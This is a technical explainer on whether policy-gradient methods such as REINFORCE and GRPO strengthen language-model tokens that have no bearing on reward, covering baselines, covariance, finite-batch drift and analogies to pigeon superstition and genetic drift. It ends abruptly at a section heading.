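# Whether policy-gradient training can reinforce token choices that are uncorrelated with reward

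## How one reward for a whole answer changes the probability of each token

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things, giving each attempt a number (the reward) for how well it turned out, and making better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to imitate text. In a common setup for mathematics problems, the model writes a full solution and a program checks the final answer. The whole solution gets a single reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training algorithm uses that number to adjust the probability of every word in the solution.

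Many words in a solution have no bearing on the result. A model that begins a sentence with "Thus" could often have begun it with "So" and reached the same answer. But if the answer is right, the update makes "Thus" more likely at that point, along with everything else in the solution. Details of the update rule determine whether thousands of such updates teach a model habits of wording that never helped it.

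### Tokens, logits and rollouts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

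Here s is the prefix, z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. The policy π is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the next token. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

Suppose that after some prefix the model writes "So" with probability 0.7 or "Thus" with probability 0.3, and that all other tokens have negligible probability. The logit of "So" is then about 0.85 higher than that of "Thus". Suppose also that the final answer is correct half the time whichever word the model writes, so the choice between them does not affect the expected reward.

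To produce an answer, the model samples one token from π, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it samples a token that marks the end. One complete answer sampled during training is a rollout. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) matches these pieces to the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning: the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the prompt and answer together are the trajectory. The paper says the match is exact because appending a token involves no chance, which leaves the training algorithm no unknown environment to model, and because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An algorithm that raises the log-probability of an answer does so through the terms of this sum, including the log-probability of "Thus", so a single reward reaches every token.

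### The REINFORCE update

The simplest rule of this kind is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for small neural networks. Williams's version for a task with one reward at the end carries over to language models almost unchanged. After each rollout, the weights θ of the network change by

Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

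The learning rate α sets the step size. The advantage, R − b, is the rollout's reward R minus a reference value b, called the baseline. The last factor sums, over all positions t, the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen token yₜ. Each gradient is called a score, and it gives the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The update moves the weights along the sum of the scores when the advantage is positive and against it when the advantage is negative.

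For a softmax, the score with respect to the chosen token's logit is 1 minus that token's probability, and the score with respect to any other token's logit is minus that other token's probability. Because "So" has probability 0.7, the score on its logit is +0.3 when the model writes "So" and −0.7 when it writes "Thus", which means the rarer choice gives the larger push.

In this example, the learning rate is 0.1, the baseline is 0.5, and, for now, training can change only the two logits. If one rollout containing "Thus" ends in a right answer, its advantage is +0.5. The logit of "Thus" then rises by 0.035, the logit of "So" falls by 0.035, and the probability of "Thus" rises from 0.300 to 0.315. If the same rollout ends in a wrong answer instead, the probability of "Thus" falls to 0.286. A right answer containing "So" has a smaller effect, raising the probability of "So" from 0.700 to 0.706.

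The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Without one, a wrong answer with reward 0 produces no update, and every right answer raises the probability of the tokens it contains. With a baseline near the average reward, training raises the probability of tokens in right answers and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the output just chosen. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a baseline lowers the variance of the updates without changing their expected value. For language models, a convenient baseline is the group mean, which is the average reward of several rollouts (a group) sampled for the same prompt.

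### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, builds on that idea, and developers have used it and its variants widely for training models to reason. For a prompt with G rollouts, rollout i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by σ puts prompts with different spreads of reward on a common scale. If three rollouts out of eight are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, "Thus" included. The older method from which GRPO descends, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token. GRPO does without that network, which saves a great deal of memory.

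Training then adjusts the weights to increase the objective

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

in which |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, so that the inner sum becomes an average over its tokens. The new ingredient is the probability ratio ρᵢₜ, the current policy's probability of a token divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO needs the ratio because trainers reuse rollouts. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. Multiplying by the ratio corrects for the difference. On the first step every ratio is 1, and the update is the REINFORCE update apart from the divisions by σ and by length.

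The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. It switches off the update to a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one rises above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε when it is negative. With ε at 0.2, if "Thus" starts with a probability of 0.3, a right answer stops raising that probability once it passes 0.36, and a wrong answer stops lowering it once it falls below 0.24. The clip is meant to keep training stable, but it can also create a bias. The standard objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models omit this penalty.

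### The worry about superstition

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known statement of this worry in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model may try several wrong approaches before it finds the right answer, Karpathy said, and then "every single token gets upweighted", including those in the wrong approaches. Researchers who design alternatives to GRPO often start from the same observation. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, object that the filler "Let me think" gets the same update as the calculation that solves the problem. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that answer questions about images, whose rewarded responses can contain generic templates and unsupported explanations alongside the useful part.

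These descriptions are nearly right for a single rewarded rollout. "The same update" is too strong, because the tokens share an advantage but each has its own score. If the model already gives each token of a stock phrase a probability of 0.99, the score on each chosen logit is only 0.01, so the phrase's probability hardly changes. The larger error is in generalizing from one rollout to many, because the same filler and wrong turns also appear in failed rollouts, where the update makes them less likely. Karpathy's own criticism was that the method is noisy, not that it favours useless tokens in the long run.

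The experiments of Khandoga and colleagues are only indirect evidence on this question. They masked one span of a solution at a time, measured how much the probability of the answer fell, and gave more weight in the update to the spans that mattered. On grade-school mathematics problems, three small models were 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate at the end of training than with uniform weights, although with three runs per setting only one of the gains was statistically significant. Random weights did about as well as uniform ones. This suggests that better-targeted credit speeds up learning, but it doesn't show that uniform credit builds up a preference for filler. They also found that for 3.5% of spans, masking made the answer more probable, and they argue that uniform weighting would wrongly reinforce these spans. It would do so in a single right answer, but if such a span lowers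 the chance of success compared with what the model might have written instead, it will appear more often in failures, and over many rollouts even uniform credit should make it less likely.

The same worry arises in psychology. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner fed hungry pigeons every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing, and six of the eight birds developed rituals such as turning in circles or tossing their heads. Skinner argued that a bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrived.

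Later experiments cast doubt on accidental reinforcement as the explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, found that all their birds came to peck at the wall around the feeder. Putting the head into the feeder, which had coincided with food most often early on, dropped out. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, saw no such pecking in their first experiment and later obtained it only sometimes, with particular strains of pigeon and extended training. But their birds behaved so much alike that Timberlake and Lucas also rejected accidental reinforcement, and attributed the behaviour to feeding habits common to the species. Skinner stood by his original observation in *Upon Further Reflection*, having repeated it many times. The pigeon experiments therefore illustrate the worry well, but they are weak evidence that accidental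 reinforcement occurs, even in pigeons.

The mechanism also differs. In Skinner's loop, an animal's frequent behaviors are rewarded more often and so become even more frequent. Under REINFORCE, a frequent token is also rewarded more often than a rare one, but each reward reinforces it less because its score is smaller. For "So" and "Thus", these two effects cancel exactly, so the expected update is zero.

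### Independence, correlation, bias and drift

Saying that a token choice "had no effect on the reward" can mean two things. A reward-independent choice leaves the whole distribution of the reward unchanged, given the prefix. A reward-uncorrelated choice only needs to have zero covariance with the reward, given the prefix, meaning that the average reward is the same with that token as without it. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the two conditions are equivalent, because the average determines the whole distribution. With graded rewards, they can differ. If "So" always led to a reward of 0.5 while "Thus" led to 0 or 1 with equal chance, the choice would be uncorrelated with the reward but not independent of it. Plain REINFORCE treats the two cases alike on average, but a method that also responds to the spread of rewards may not.

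Both definitions hold the prefix fixed, which avoids a common misreading of training logs. If a model writes "Thus" mostly on problems it finds easy, "Thus" will appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, even if swapping it for "So" wouldn't change the chance of a right answer. The definitions also count everything that follows the token. If "Thus" tended to lead the model into a more careful derivation, it would raise the reward, and reinforcing it would be correct even though the word looks cosmetic. Resampling can test for this. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) returns to an intermediate point in a solution and samples several new continuations from there, so that differences in outcome reflect the decision made at that point. In the running example, resampling after "So" and after "Thus" would give about half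 right answers in both cases.

Bias is a nonzero expected update to a choice whose true policy gradient is zero, meaning that a small shift in its probability would not change the expected reward. Drift is any lasting change in the probability of such a choice, whether from bias or chance. The single rollout that raised "Thus" from 0.300 to 0.315 involved no bias, since a wrong answer was just as likely and would have lowered it. But the change lasts, because the model samples its next rollouts with "Thus" at 0.315 and nothing in the reward returns it to 0.300. Over many training runs from the same starting point, chance alone would raise the probability of "Thus" in some and lower it in others, whereas a bias would tend to move it in the same direction each time.

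Chance can strongly affect which choice a policy learns. Williams discussed a two-action form of REINFORCE that is known to end up making the same choice every time, and noted that this may be the worse choice, even though the expected change is always towards the better one. When neither option is better, as with "So" and "Thus", the expected change is zero, and chance determines which one the policy ends up choosing.

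## Why the expected update is zero

The updates for "So" and "Thus" cancel because token probabilities at a given prefix sum to 1, so making one token more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. The same cancellation occurs with more than two words and with probabilities other than 0.7 and 0.3.

### The score averages to zero

At a prefix s, the policy might choose any token a in the vocabulary, and each choice has its own score. Averaging the scores, with each token counted in proportion to its probability, gives

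Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so the π in front cancels the π in the denominator. The second step swaps the sum and the gradient, which is valid because the vocabulary is finite. The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the network's weights are, so the gradient of the sum is zero. This holds for gradients with respect to every weight in the network, as well as the logits. Williams proved the identity in an appendix in 1992. It has no standard name, but OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a free course on reinforcement learning, proposes "Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma".

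In the running example, the score on the logit of "So" is +0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The expected score is also zero for any token in a vocabulary of any size. A token with probability p receives a score of 1 − p on its own logit with probability p and a score of −p with probability 1 − p, which gives an expected score of p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

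REINFORCE multiplies each score by the reward. Let Q(s, a) be the average reward of rollouts that reach the prefix s and continue with the token a. Leaving out the learning rate, the expected update at this position is

E[R ∇ log π(a | s)] = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

If the choice is reward-independent, Q(s, a) is the same for every token. It therefore factors out of the sum over tokens, and the remaining sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change this result, because Q(s, a) − b is also the same for every token.

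This argument doesn't require the rewards to average zero. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a task that gives every answer a reward of 1. The expected update is still zero at every prefix, even though, without a baseline, every update makes the chosen tokens more likely. When the model writes "Thus", the update lowers the probability of "So", and when it writes "So", the update lowers the probability of "Thus", so the effects cancel on average.

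This table lists the four possible outcomes in the running example, where half the answers are right whichever word the model writes. The last two columns give the reward (or advantage) times the score on the logit of "So".

| Word and answer | Probability | Score on "So" | Update, no baseline | Update, baseline 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So", right | 0.35 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| "So", wrong | 0.35 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.15 |
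| "Thus", right | 0.15 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.35 |
| "Thus", wrong | 0.15 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.0525 |

Suppose instead that "Thus" led to a right answer 60% of the time and "So" 50% of the time. The average reward at this prefix would be 0.53, and the expected update to the logit of "Thus" would be 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.53) = +0.021, with −0.021 for "So". The same update rule therefore reinforces a useful word in expectation but not a useless one, even though the algorithm has no label for which word in the answer mattered.

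### The gradient as a covariance

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Applied to the reward and the score at one prefix, and rearranged, the definition becomes

E[R ∇ log π] = E[R] · E[∇ log π] + Cov(R, ∇ log π)

Marek and Ryabinin split the update in this way. The first term is the average reward from this prefix times the average score. It does not depend on which token led to which reward, so if policy-gradient training reinforced whatever tokens the model happened to choose when reward was high, the effect would appear in this term. The identity makes the term zero, leaving only the covariance.

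Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, apply the same idea to whole answers, showing that the gradient of the expected reward is the covariance between an answer's reward and its score. They also write the token-level update as a sum of covariances, one per token, each computed with the prefix held fixed and then averaged over prefixes. Williams had already described REINFORCE in words as a method that measures the correlation between variations in local behaviour and variations in overall performance.

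For a single logit the covariance takes a simple form. Write V(s) for the average reward from the prefix s over all possible next tokens. The expected update to the logit of token a is then

π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

which is also the covariance between the reward and the event of choosing a. A reward-uncorrelated choice is by definition one for which this covariance is zero, so plain REINFORCE leaves its logit alone on average even if the choice changes the spread of the rewards. (With three or more tokens, the probability of an uncorrelated token can still move, because the softmax makes it depend on the logits of the others.)

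### Easy prompts and promising prefixes

Training does not reinforce a word merely because it is common on easy prompts. For example, suppose half the training prompts are easy, with 90% right answers, and half are hard, with 10%. The model writes "Thus" with probability 0.5 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, and the word does not affect whether an answer is right on either kind. "Thus" will then appear in 46% of the right answers and only 14% of the wrong ones, because it is more common on easy prompts.

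This pattern doesn't affect the expected update. On an easy prompt, the score on the logit of "Thus" is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. On a hard prompt, it is +0.9 one time in ten and −0.1 nine times in ten. Both average zero, so it doesn't matter that the rewards multiplying them are high on easy prompts and low on hard ones. A badly chosen baseline doesn't change this. If the trainer subtracted 0.5 on every prompt, tokens would have an average advantage of +0.4 on easy prompts and −0.4 on hard ones, but the expected update would still be zero on both. Counting words in right and wrong answers compares different prompts, while the update in effect compares only tokens that the model could have chosen at the same prefix.

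Much the same thing happens within a single answer. Suppose the group mean is 0.5, but one rollout has reached a correct intermediate result from which the model succeeds 90% of the time. Whatever the model writes next will have an average advantage of +0.4. Filler that tends to follow good work therefore receives positive advantages on average, which is probably the most persuasive reason to worry about superstition, but the expected update is still zero because "So" and "Thus" both receive the +0.4. The model writes "So" with probability 0.7, which raises the logit of "So" by 0.4 × 0.3 on average, and "Thus" with probability 0.3, which lowers that logit by 0.4 × 0.7. Weighted by their probabilities, the increase and the decrease are both 0.084, so they cancel.

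The credit for the intermediate result goes to the tokens that produced it. At the earlier prefix, where the model could still go wrong, the correct step has a higher Q than the alternatives, so training raises its logit. Once the model has taken that step, every possible next token follows the same improved prefix, so the improvement does not favor one token over another.

Marek and Ryabinin point out that subtracting the group mean does not remove these positive and negative averages, because it makes the advantages sum to zero over the rollouts for a prompt but not at each prefix inside them. These averages don't affect the expected update as long as the average score is exactly zero. But if the program that generates the rollouts gives tokens slightly different probabilities from the program that computes the gradients, the average score is no longer zero, and its product with a nonzero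 average advantage isn't zero either.

OpenAI treats a related case, in which a task gives rewards along the way instead of only at the end. Multiplying an action's score by the total reward then includes rewards that came before the action, which it can't have influenced. The terms from these earlier rewards have zero mean, so they don't bias learning, but they add variance, so removing them gives an equally accurate estimate from fewer rollouts.

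### What a baseline changes

A baseline b(s) may take a different value at every prefix s. It subtracts b(s) times the average score from the expected update at s, and the average score is zero. The proof therefore works for any baseline that isn't affected by the choice of token, even a bad estimate of the expected reward or a number picked at random.

Taken literally, the group mean violates this requirement. The mean of eight rewards includes the reward of the very rollout to which the trainer applies it, and that reward may depend on the chosen token. Han and Hu show why the violation is harmless. Let bᵢ be the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts, which does satisfy the requirement because the rollouts are independent of one another. The group mean μ equals (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) / G, so

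Rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1) / G) (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

With eight rollouts, using the group mean instead of the stricter baseline multiplies every update by 7/8. An expected update that is zero under the stricter baseline therefore stays zero under the group mean.

What a baseline does change is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the update from its mean. For a reward-independent choice, the variance of a one-sample update to the logit of a token with probability p is

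p(1 − p) [Var(R) + (V(s) − b)²]

In the running example, p(1 − p) is 0.21 and the variance of the reward is 0.25. Without a baseline, V(s) − b is 0.5, the bracket is 0.5, and the variance of the update is 0.105. A baseline of 0.5 removes the second term in the bracket and halves the variance to 0.0525. No baseline can reduce the variance further for this choice, because the randomness of the reward remains.

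The reduction in variance can be much larger. At the promising prefix, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, the variance is 0.189 without a baseline. Subtracting the group mean of 0.5 reduces it to 0.0525, and subtracting 0.9, the true value at that prefix, reduces it to 0.0189. This is why PPO trains a second network to estimate the value at each prefix. GRPO has no such network, so its updates are noisier.

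For complete answers, using the mean reward as the baseline does not generally minimize the variance of the gradient estimate. Han and Hu, following earlier work by Greensmith and colleagues, show that the optimal baseline is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each answer's score. Longer answers have larger scores, and length tends to correlate with reward, so the optimal baseline may differ noticeably from the mean. A poorly chosen baseline means that training needs more samples, but it does not bias the gradient estimate.

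Lower variance can also affect what the policy finally learns. Williams's two-action learner has no baseline and can settle on the worse action. If its rewards are always positive, say 2 for the better action and 1 for the worse, each update reinforces whichever action was taken. A baseline between the two rewards, such as 1.5, leaves the expected update unchanged but makes every update favour the better action.

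### One reward for every token

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call GRPO's shared advantage a fundamental failure of credit assignment (working out which actions deserve credit for an outcome) because it gives a rollout's filler as much credit as its decisive step.

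The reward of a single rollout is an unbiased but noisy sample of Q(s, a). Over many rollouts, the average reward is higher for a decisive calculation than for its alternatives, but the same for filler as for its alternatives.

Another of their results even works against the worry. They show that the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all eight rollouts for a prompt open with the same "Let me think", the prefixes and the tokens in that phrase are identical, and so are the scores. The update to the phrase is then one fixed vector multiplied by the sum of the advantages, so it is zero in that very batch and not merely on average. (This holds for the plain form they analyse, which doesn't divide by length.)

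Mishra and colleagues suggest that uniform credit pushes models towards learning whole templates, but their experiment doesn't test this directly. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and measured how many independent directions the gradients from a group of rollouts covered. The gradients covered about two directions for groups of two, four and eight, although eight rollouts could have covered seven. This is evidence that the model learns less from a group than the group's size would suggest, but it doesn't show that filler became more probable.

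He, Xia and colleagues (2025) defend using a single reward for the whole answer in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They assume that each token has a true reward that nobody can measure, and that the answer's reward is the sum of these. They prove that an update using only the total then has the same expected value as one using the individual rewards. The rewards of earlier tokens drop out of the expected update because, given the prefix, they don't depend on the current choice. A single reward therefore gives an update in the right direction on average. The title claims more than this, since the theorem doesn't cover how many rollouts it takes for the average to emerge.

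Averaging out the noise can take many rollouts. In the version of the example where "Thus" raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the expected update to its logit is 0.021, but a single update has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Even after averaging over roughly 120 rollouts that pass through this prefix, the standard deviation is as large as the expected update. This is a good reason to want a method that scores each step correctly, since it would need far fewer rollouts.

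Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that, with one reward at the end, treating the whole answer as a single action gives the same update, and so the same noise, as treating each token as a separate action. The variance of the update for an answer of T tokens contains T variances, one per token, and a covariance for each of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If those covariances are all positive, the total can grow with the square of the length. Jang summarizes this by saying that credit assignment is, in the worst case, quadratically hard for long answers.

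When the reward is 0 or 1, a long stretch of irrelevant tokens adds noise in proportion to its length, rather than to the square of its length as in the worst case. A pair of tokens contributes no covariance if the later one has no effect on the reward, because the later token's score averages to zero whatever came before it.

### The general rule and its assumptions

The proof assumes very little about rewards. Let W be the number that multiplies a token's score in the update, whether that is a reward, an advantage, or a rescaled advantage. The expected update is zero when the average of W, given the prefix, does not depend on which token the policy chose. W can be large, always positive, or random, and it can depend on the prompt, the text so far, and the outcomes of the other rollouts in the group.

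GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards passes this test if the choice is independent of reward, because the advantage depends only on the rewards, and their distribution is the same after "So" as after "Thus". If the choice is only uncorrelated with reward, the test can fail, because the choice can change the spread of the rewards and therefore the average of W.

Training is meant to produce an update when W depends on the token because the token changes the expected reward. Dependence for any other reason biases the update. The result that the expected update is zero relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail in real training runs.

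- The rollouts come from the current policy. The first step of the proof cancels the probability with which the model samples a token against the probability inside the score, and this works only if the two are the same. Reusing rollouts after an update, or generating them with software that computes slightly different probabilities, breaks the cancellation unless the algorithm corrects for it exactly.
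- No other factor in the weight depends on the token. The probability ratio does depend on it, and when an algorithm uses the full ratio, this dependence is precisely the correction that old rollouts need. Limiting the ratio makes the correction inexact. Han and Hu show that the average weighted score at a prefix is then generally nonzero.
- The trainer takes plain gradient steps. The proof concerns the average gradient, and a step proportional to the gradient inherits its average. Most language models learn with optimizers that rescale each gradient using a running record of earlier ones, and a rescaled quantity can have a nonzero average even when the original averages zero.
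- The average runs over infinitely many samples. A real batch contains a limited number of rollouts, and "Thus" may happen to land in more of the right ones. Averaging over many batches from one fixed policy would remove the discrepancy, but training changes the policy after every batch, which leaves room for drift without bias.

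## Chance correlations in finite batches

Suppose eight rollouts reach the point where the model chooses between "So" and "Thus". Two continue with "Thus", and both happen to end in right answers. The other six continue with "So", and only two are right. The choice of word still has no effect on the answer, but the update uses only this group, in which "Thus" has a success rate of 100% and "So" has one of 33%.

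With the group mean of 0.5 as the baseline, the average update to the logit of "Thus" is +0.125. This is the group's measured covariance between writing "Thus" and answering correctly. The true covariance is zero, and the measured one would approach zero in a very large group, but in a group of eight it is usually nonzero.

With a baseline of 0.5, the update to either logit from a single rollout has a standard deviation of √0.0525, or about 0.229. Averaging over G independent rollouts divides this by √G, giving about 0.081 for a group of 8 and 0.057 for a group of 16. Subtracting the group's own mean instead of 0.5 lowers these slightly, to 0.076 and 0.055. An update of +0.125 from a group of 8 is therefore ordinary chance variation, about 1.5 standard deviations from zero. Doubling the number of rollouts reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, and by less if the rollouts in a group are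 correlated.

### A random walk in the logits

With a learning rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, a typical step moves the logits of "So" and "Thus" by 0.0081 each, in opposite directions. This changes the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, by 0.016. The probability of "Thus" shifts by only about 0.003, but the next step starts from the new value.

Such a process is a random walk. Its steps are as likely to cancel as to add up, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The table shows the range containing about two-thirds of training runs, all starting with "Thus" at 0.30. For comparison, the last column shows the noise-free result if "Thus" led to a right answer 60% of the time and "So" 50%.

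| Steps | Chance alone, groups of 8 | Chance alone, groups of 16 | "Thus" truly better, no noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 to 0.42 | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.92 |

After 10 steps, a useless word that has gained probability by chance looks much like a useful one. After 1,000 steps the two are easy to tell apart, because a real advantage pushes the probability in the same direction at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, at least until the probability nears 1. Small advantages are still hard to distinguish from chance. If a word raises the success rate by about one percentage point, the effect of that advantage over 1,000 steps with groups of eight is roughly as large as the typical change due to chance.

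A lower learning rate reduces the effect of chance correlations. If a trainer halves the rate and takes twice as many steps, a useful word gains about as much as before, but the random drift from chance correlations is only 71% as large, because the updates average over more samples before the policy has moved far.

These step counts do not apply to a real network, where the learning rate acts on billions of weights instead of directly on two logits. The example also assumes that all eight rollouts share the same prefix, as they do at the first token of an answer. Far into a long solution, usually only one rollout reaches any given prefix. Its contribution to the group average has a standard deviation of 0.029, so the token probabilities at that prefix change more slowly, apart from the effects of updates elsewhere on the shared weights.

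Chance has a much smaller effect on a habit that spans many prompts. As an extreme case, suppose the network had a single preference between "So" and "Thus" that it applied once in every answer. A batch of 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each would average 2,048 samples, and the standard deviation of the update would fall to 0.005. After 1,000 steps, the probability of "Thus" would be between 0.293 and 0.307 in two-thirds of runs. Chance in independent rollouts is therefore a good explanation for arbitrary choices on particular prompts, but a poor one for a verbal habit that spreads through all of a model's answers, unless the batches are small or the effective steps are much larger.

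The walk also slows down on a prompt that the model has nearly mastered, because rewards hardly vary. At a success rate of 99%, the standard deviation of the update for a group of eight is 0.016 instead of 0.081, if the trainer does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards. The useful part of the gradient also fades, and it can fade faster than the noise. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found that the noise of REINFORCE typically grows relative to the true gradient as a policy approaches the optimum. They studied control problems with continuous actions, so their result is only suggestive for language models.

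The walk also slows when one option becomes rare. At a probability of 0.3, the log-odds takes about 3,800 steps to drift by 1. At a probability of 0.01, it takes about 80,000, because the model seldom writes the rare word and the score for the common one is tiny. A word that becomes rare by chance can therefore stay rare for the rest of training, even though the expected update did not make it rare.

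### Genetic drift

Population genetics has a close parallel. In the Wright–Fisher model, each member of a new generation copies its gene from a randomly chosen member of the previous one. If two variants of a gene are equally good for survival, the expected frequency of each stays the same, but the actual frequency changes by chance, and the changes accumulate. Geneticists call this genetic drift. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) remarks that "genetic diffusion" would be a better name. In the mathematics of random processes, "drift" means the average direction of movement and "diffusion" means the random scatter around it, and genetic drift consists only of scatter.

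Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply the comparison to GRPO. They group a model's answers to a prompt into a few recurring solution methods and treat these as competing types in a population. Methods with above-average rewards spread, as under natural selection. Estimating the average from only G rollouts adds a random term to the selection term. The random term's size is proportional to the learning rate and to G^(−1/2), as in the random walk above.

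In their neutral case, the program that checks answers is no better than chance because it accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. The selection term is then zero, so every probability stays at its starting value in the equations for the average. With a finite group, the probabilities still change at random. Their experiments trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse. These results support the selection term but provide little evidence about the random term, which rests on the derivation.

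The derivation also needs a correction before it applies to plain REINFORCE. Rad and colleagues compute the covariance of the scores, which has the Wright–Fisher form, and then add noise of that form to the probabilities. But scores change logits, and a change in a logit has little effect on a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. In the Wright–Fisher model, the variance of one generation's change in a frequency p is proportional to p(1 − p). For plain REINFORCE with two options, the variance of one step's change in p is

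4α² Var(R) [p(1 − p)]³ / G

where α is the learning rate. For the running example with groups of eight, this equals the variance in a population of about 18,000. The difference in form matters for rare types. Compared with its steps at a frequency of 0.3, a gene at 0.01 still takes steps about a fifth as large, while for a token the steps shrink to about a hundredth. Genes therefore die out by chance in a finite number of generations, but a softmax never brings a token's probability to zero.

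### How zero-mean noise shifts the average probability

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derive a similar equation, and it contains a term that the simple picture of selection and chance lacks. They study a bandit, a task with a single choice among several options (arms) and an immediate reward. With two arms, if x is the probability of the first arm and r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards, the average change in x per step is

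α x(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2)(1 − 2x) m

The factor m is positive and grows with the noise in the rewards and with the gap between the rewards and the baseline. The first term, selection, is zero when the two arms are equally good, but the second term remains. The second term is positive when x is below one half and negative when x is above it, so on average it moves the policy towards even odds. The authors call it "mutations" because mutation back and forth at equal rates has the same form in the geneticist Motoo Kimura's equation for competing gene variants. A separate random term corresponds to genetic drift.

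The term comes from the curvature of the softmax, not from any mutation in the policy, and it already appears in the running example. In the first section, one rollout raised or lowered the logit of "Thus" by 0.035. To four decimal places, its probability rose from 0.3000 to 0.3149 or fell to 0.2855. The changes in the logit cancel, but the probability rises by 0.0149 or falls by only 0.0145, so its average after the update is 0.3002.

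The curve that turns log-odds into probability is S-shaped. Below one half it gets steeper on the way up, so an upward step gains more than an equal downward step loses, and above one half the reverse is true. If v is the variance of one step in the log-odds, the average probability changes by about

½ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) v

The proof in the previous section guarantees that a reward-independent choice has an expected update of zero in the weights and, for a softmax with adjustable logits, in the logits. It does not guarantee this for the probabilities, but their expected shift is small, about 0.00001 per step with groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the average probability of "Thus" over many runs would be about 0.31 instead of 0.30, while individual runs would typically have moved by about 0.11 in either direction. The average shift is toward the less common word,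 so it cannot explain why a model would come to overuse a word it already prefers.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin derive their equation for the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that rescales each update according to how strongly the weights affect the policy's probabilities. For a softmax, the variant adds α(R − b)/π(a) to the logit of the chosen action and leaves the others unchanged. Rare actions get very large updates, which exactly offset their rarity, so the average update still favours neither of two equally good actions. But the noise no longer fades near 0 and 1, and the pull towards even odds is strong at these extremes, where under plain REINFORCE it nearly vanishes. Selection scales with α and the pull with α², so a large learning rate keeps the policy away from certainty, while a small one lets it settle on the better arm. Their analysis of how to balance the two gives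 a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps taken.

### Entropy under random rewards

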